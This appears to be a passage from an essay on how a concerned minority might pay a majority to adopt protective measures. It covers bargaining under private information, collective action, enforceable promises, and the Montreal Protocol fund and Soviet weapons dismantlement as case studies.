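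Bargaining can work better when each side knows less. In one of Schottmüller's examples, the buyer learns only whether the value is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether the cost is below 2/3. They trade at a price of 1/2 when both conditions hold, and capture 89 percent of the possible gains. With four levels of information on each side, the best arrangement he found captures 97.5 percent. People with less private knowledge have less to hide, so two sides may agree more easily when they have only rough estimates of what a measure would cost and achieve than when they have exact private figures.

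### Why cheap protection can escape the theorem

The impossibility result holds only when the two ranges overlap. Suppose everyone knows that a measure would cost the majority at most 1 unit and is worth at least 5 to the minority. Both sides would then accept a price of 3 whatever the true numbers are, so the deal always goes through without anyone having to reveal theirs. The optimists have this situation in mind.

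The two sides could still disagree over whether the minority should give 2 or 4. A mediator or a customary rate can settle this, but a minority that announces how much it would give invites the extortion described earlier.

The minority must also be able to pay what preventing the outcome is worth to it. Suppose a group would give up almost anything to prevent an outcome but has only 0.6 units, and the measure costs the majority an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The group can offer at most 0.6, so the majority refuses 40 percent of the time.

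One advantage of caring more is that the group that dreads the outcome doesn't lower its offer to keep a profit, so it misses fewer deals. A buyer for whom the measure was worth exactly 0.6 would do best by offering only 0.3, and the majority would then refuse 70 percent of the time. This advantage doesn't appear in Nash's model, where both sides are assumed to know everything.

### When many people must agree or pay

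The escape becomes much harder when many people have to consent. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that everyone must agree to, where only the individuals themselves know how much they would gain or lose. As the number of people grows, the chance of a yes falls to zero, even when yes is the better answer overall. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is better overall.

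Suppose a measure needs the consent of every owner of some resource. Each owner would lose something between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the minority can pay 0.8 per owner. The average loss is 0.5, so with many owners the minority almost certainly has more than enough money to compensate them all. But it can't tell who would lose the most, so it offers everyone 0.8.

| Owners who must consent | Chance that the minority could cover their total loss | Chance that all accept 0.8 |
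|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 11% |
| 100 | almost certain | practically zero |

A single owner with a loss above 0.8 is enough to prevent the deal, even though every owner here answers honestly, unlike the hold-out who demanded 300 times his loss.

Offering everyone 1 unit would solve the problem, since nobody can lose more than that. But the minority would then have to pay 100 units, although the owners' total loss is probably about half that. Cheap protection therefore needs a larger margin when many owners must consent. The minority should compare its means with the highest loss anyone might plausibly suffer rather than the average.

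A law that binds everyone once a majority approves would be easier to obtain. If each of the 100 owners received 0.6 and voted in their own interest, the law would pass about 97 percent of the time. But roughly 40 owners would lose more than they received, and the minority would be relying on the law to override those owners.

The same difficulty exists within the minority. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to provide things that all their members want, because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose a measure costs $1 million, and each of 10,000 people would give up $500 to have it. A donation of $100 from each would cover the cost, but no single donation is likely to decide whether the campaign reaches its target, so each person is tempted to keep the money and hope that the others pay. The campaign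 can't exclude non-donors the way a club excludes people who don't pay their dues, because preventing an outcome benefits everyone who dreads it.

Olson thought that groups do better when they are small or when one member gains enough to pay most of the cost alone. If one of the 10,000 people is willing to pay $1.5 million for the measure, that person can buy it alone. The others then get it for nothing, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. This may be unfair to the large donor, but it protects what the group cares about. A minority with a few very rich or very committed members can therefore be stronger than a larger one whose resources are spread evenly.

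Organisation can partly make up for the lack of such members. *Organizing for Collective Action* models groups whose members each know privately what a contribution would cost them. It compares unorganised groups with organised ones, with or without the power to transfer money and coerce members. Very large groups still tend to fail, but if members report honestly and do what the organisation asks, a group's chances fall much more slowly as it grows. Even a very large group can then have a reasonable chance of success.

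### Promises and built-in protection

Once the two sides agree, the majority has to carry out the deal. The earlier example of a 2 percent minority assumed that the majority would govern with the protective measure in place. But if the minority gives up its chance of winning in return for a promise, the majority can break the promise and regain the half a percent it loses to the measure. It will keep the promise only if it is mildly concerned about the outcome, if someone else enforces the deal, or if it minds breaking a promise.

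The alternative is to install the measure before the minority gives anything up, in a form that is hard to remove. This may take more of what the majority values. In the table, the built-in version takes 1 percent instead of half a percent, and the majority keeps its promise only one time in five.

| | Majority expects | Minority expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Promise kept 20% of the time | 0.999 | 0.18 |
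| Measure built in beforehand | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Both sides prefer either deal to fighting. A weak minority should accept even a very doubtful promise if nothing better is on offer, because it would do so badly in a fight. Fearon's declining state, by contrast, still has enough strength to make war attractive. A weak minority is therefore more likely to make a deal that the majority later breaks than to refuse one out of distrust. It should hold out for the built-in version where it can, and the majority can grant that version and still do better than it would by fighting.

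Tomasik is more hopeful about promises between parties that deal with each other repeatedly. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the strategies that did best cooperated first and answered betrayal with betrayal. But Fearon points out that repetition doesn't help when one betrayal can eliminate the other side. He compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A majority that has won permanent control need not fear later retaliation. A minority that supplies votes or money every year can stop supplying them, so it should prefer deals in which both sides deliver in instalments.

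The minority has to keep checking a promise for as long as it lasts, and it needs some way to respond to a violation. A built-in measure takes more work at the start, because the minority has to confirm that the measure works, that nobody has left a way around it, and that removing it would be slow or visible. After that, occasional checks may be enough. For example, inspectors have to keep returning to a missile silo that a country has promised not to use, but if the country destroys the silo, they can watch the demolition once, and satellites can spot an attempt to rebuild it.

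Distance makes deals harder to enforce. In Tomasik's imagined federation of galaxies, the parties could send inspectors to check whether each galaxy was keeping its side of a bargain, but a galaxy that wanted to cheat could destroy the inspectors. He thinks it would work better if every galaxy contained a balanced mix of factions, so that each faction could watch the others locally. Similarly, a minority on Earth with its own people inside a laboratory or ministry has less need to trust official reports.

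The people who install a permanent measure may have misunderstood the danger, and their successors will find the measure hard to correct. Permanent measures therefore suit simple prohibitions better than detailed instructions. They also depend on institutions that can keep a deal in force over time. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that societies with better institutions for cooperation can reach compromises that others can't, however intelligent the people involved.

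### When money makes people angrier

Tomasik's warning that offers of money can backfire has some experimental support. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues studied 601 Israeli settlers, 719 Palestinian refugees and 535 Palestinian students. Many participants treated an issue in the conflict as sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any benefit. For some settlers this issue was the land, and for many Palestinians it was the refugees' right to return.

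The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of several hypothetical peace deals. The basic version required participants to give up something they held sacred in return for peace. Another added a material benefit, such as money. In a third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred. For the settlers, this meant the Palestinians would renounce the right of return.

Among participants who held the issue sacred, adding the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition to the deal. A painful concession by the other side reduced both, although it brought no material gain. The first result is more surprising, because an economist would not expect extra money to make a deal less attractive.

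These were reactions to imaginary deals during a violent conflict, and nobody had to decide whether to accept one. The results also don't apply to a truly indifferent majority, which gives up nothing it holds sacred. But members of a real majority may hold some of the relevant things sacred, such as a traditional way of farming or the freedom to do research. A campaigner who offered them money might then do worse than one who asked for nothing.

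The concerned minority is more likely than the majority to hold something sacred, so offering it money to accept a weaker safeguard could make it less willing to compromise. The majority might make a compromise easier, without giving anything up, by admitting that the minority's fears are reasonable. The experiments support the idea that such admissions help only indirectly, because the concessions they tested were large.

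### Paying to save the ozone layer

In two international agreements, the parties most worried about a danger paid others to reduce it. The payers in both cases were rich and powerful states, so the agreements are evidence that paid protection can work, but not that a weak minority could obtain it.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries used little of these chemicals at the time, but China and India expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators. Both stayed out at first and argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay for the alternatives. In London in 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, to which industrialised countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments. They planned to spend $160 million in the first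 three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did.

The United States resisted a fund until shortly before the London meeting because it did not want to set a precedent for climate negotiations. But like the large contributors Olson described, it had a strong reason to pay. Its government had already estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to Americans even if no other country followed.

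The Fund pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. A factory knows this cost better than the Fund does and has an incentive to exaggerate it, so the Fund's executive committee limited what it would pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated in each industry, rather like the fixed price in the bargaining example. The committee also refused to pay for converting capacity that companies installed after July 1995. This removed the incentive to build a polluting factory to be paid for closing it, an incentive that the buyers of HFC-23 credits failed to remove. Donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats on the committee, so neither group can outvote the other.

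Countries have contributed more than $4 billion to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Developing countries ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs by 2010. The money was only part of the reason, because the Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. The Fund still operates, and in 2023 governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for the following three years, partly to help countries cut back on the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs.

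Under the larger agreements, the Fund pays countries in instalments once independent checks confirm that they have met their targets. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC factories, and China closed the last of them in 2007.

Several years later, the protection weakened. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that global emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase came from eastern China. Investigators from EIA, the group that had campaigned over HFC-23, found foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities then tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the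 way back to their earlier level.

The factories that took the Fund's money had closed, but nothing prevented others from making CFC-11 in secret. China's promise to keep the chemical out of use needed continuing checks, and the violation did not appear in official reports. Scientists detected it because their instruments happened to be downwind. Many regions had no comparable stations, so similar cheating elsewhere might have lasted longer.

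### Dismantling Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, whose governments could barely pay the soldiers guarding the weapons. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying them. The programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, cost roughly that much a year for most of the next two decades.

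By 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. By 2013, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, along with submarines, bombers and silos. Some of this would have happened anyway, because arms-control treaties already required large cuts and Russia could not afford to maintain so many weapons, but American money made the work faster and safer. The four governments had their own good reasons to want the weapons secure, so the United States was paying for something they already partly wanted.

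The United States mostly supplied equipment and hired contractors instead of handing over cash, and its agreements let American officials examine how the recipients used the equipment. Inspectors under the arms-control treaties could confirm that missiles and silos were gone.

Checks on other projects were weaker. The programme spent nearly $100 million on a Russian plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. It also spent more than $300 million on a plutonium storage site at Mayak, but the two governments never agreed on how to confirm that the material inside came from weapons.

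Both sides eventually lost interest in parts of the deal. Around 2000, Congress withheld funding for two years from a plant for destroying Russian chemical weapons, because members doubted that Russia was disclosing its full stockpile or paying its share. Russia grew richer and became less willing to give Americans access to its military sites. It let the main agreement expire in 2013 and accepted a narrower one. At the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea, it ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security.

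Russia had accepted the inspections partly because it needed the money, and it withdrew its cooperation once it no longer did. The withdrawal did not reverse the destruction of missiles under the programme, but it left Russia solely responsible for securing the remaining nuclear material, which requires guards, fences and regular maintenance.

In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had sent away its warheads and dismantled its missiles, so it could not easily reverse its side of the deal, and nobody was bound to enforce the promises it had received.
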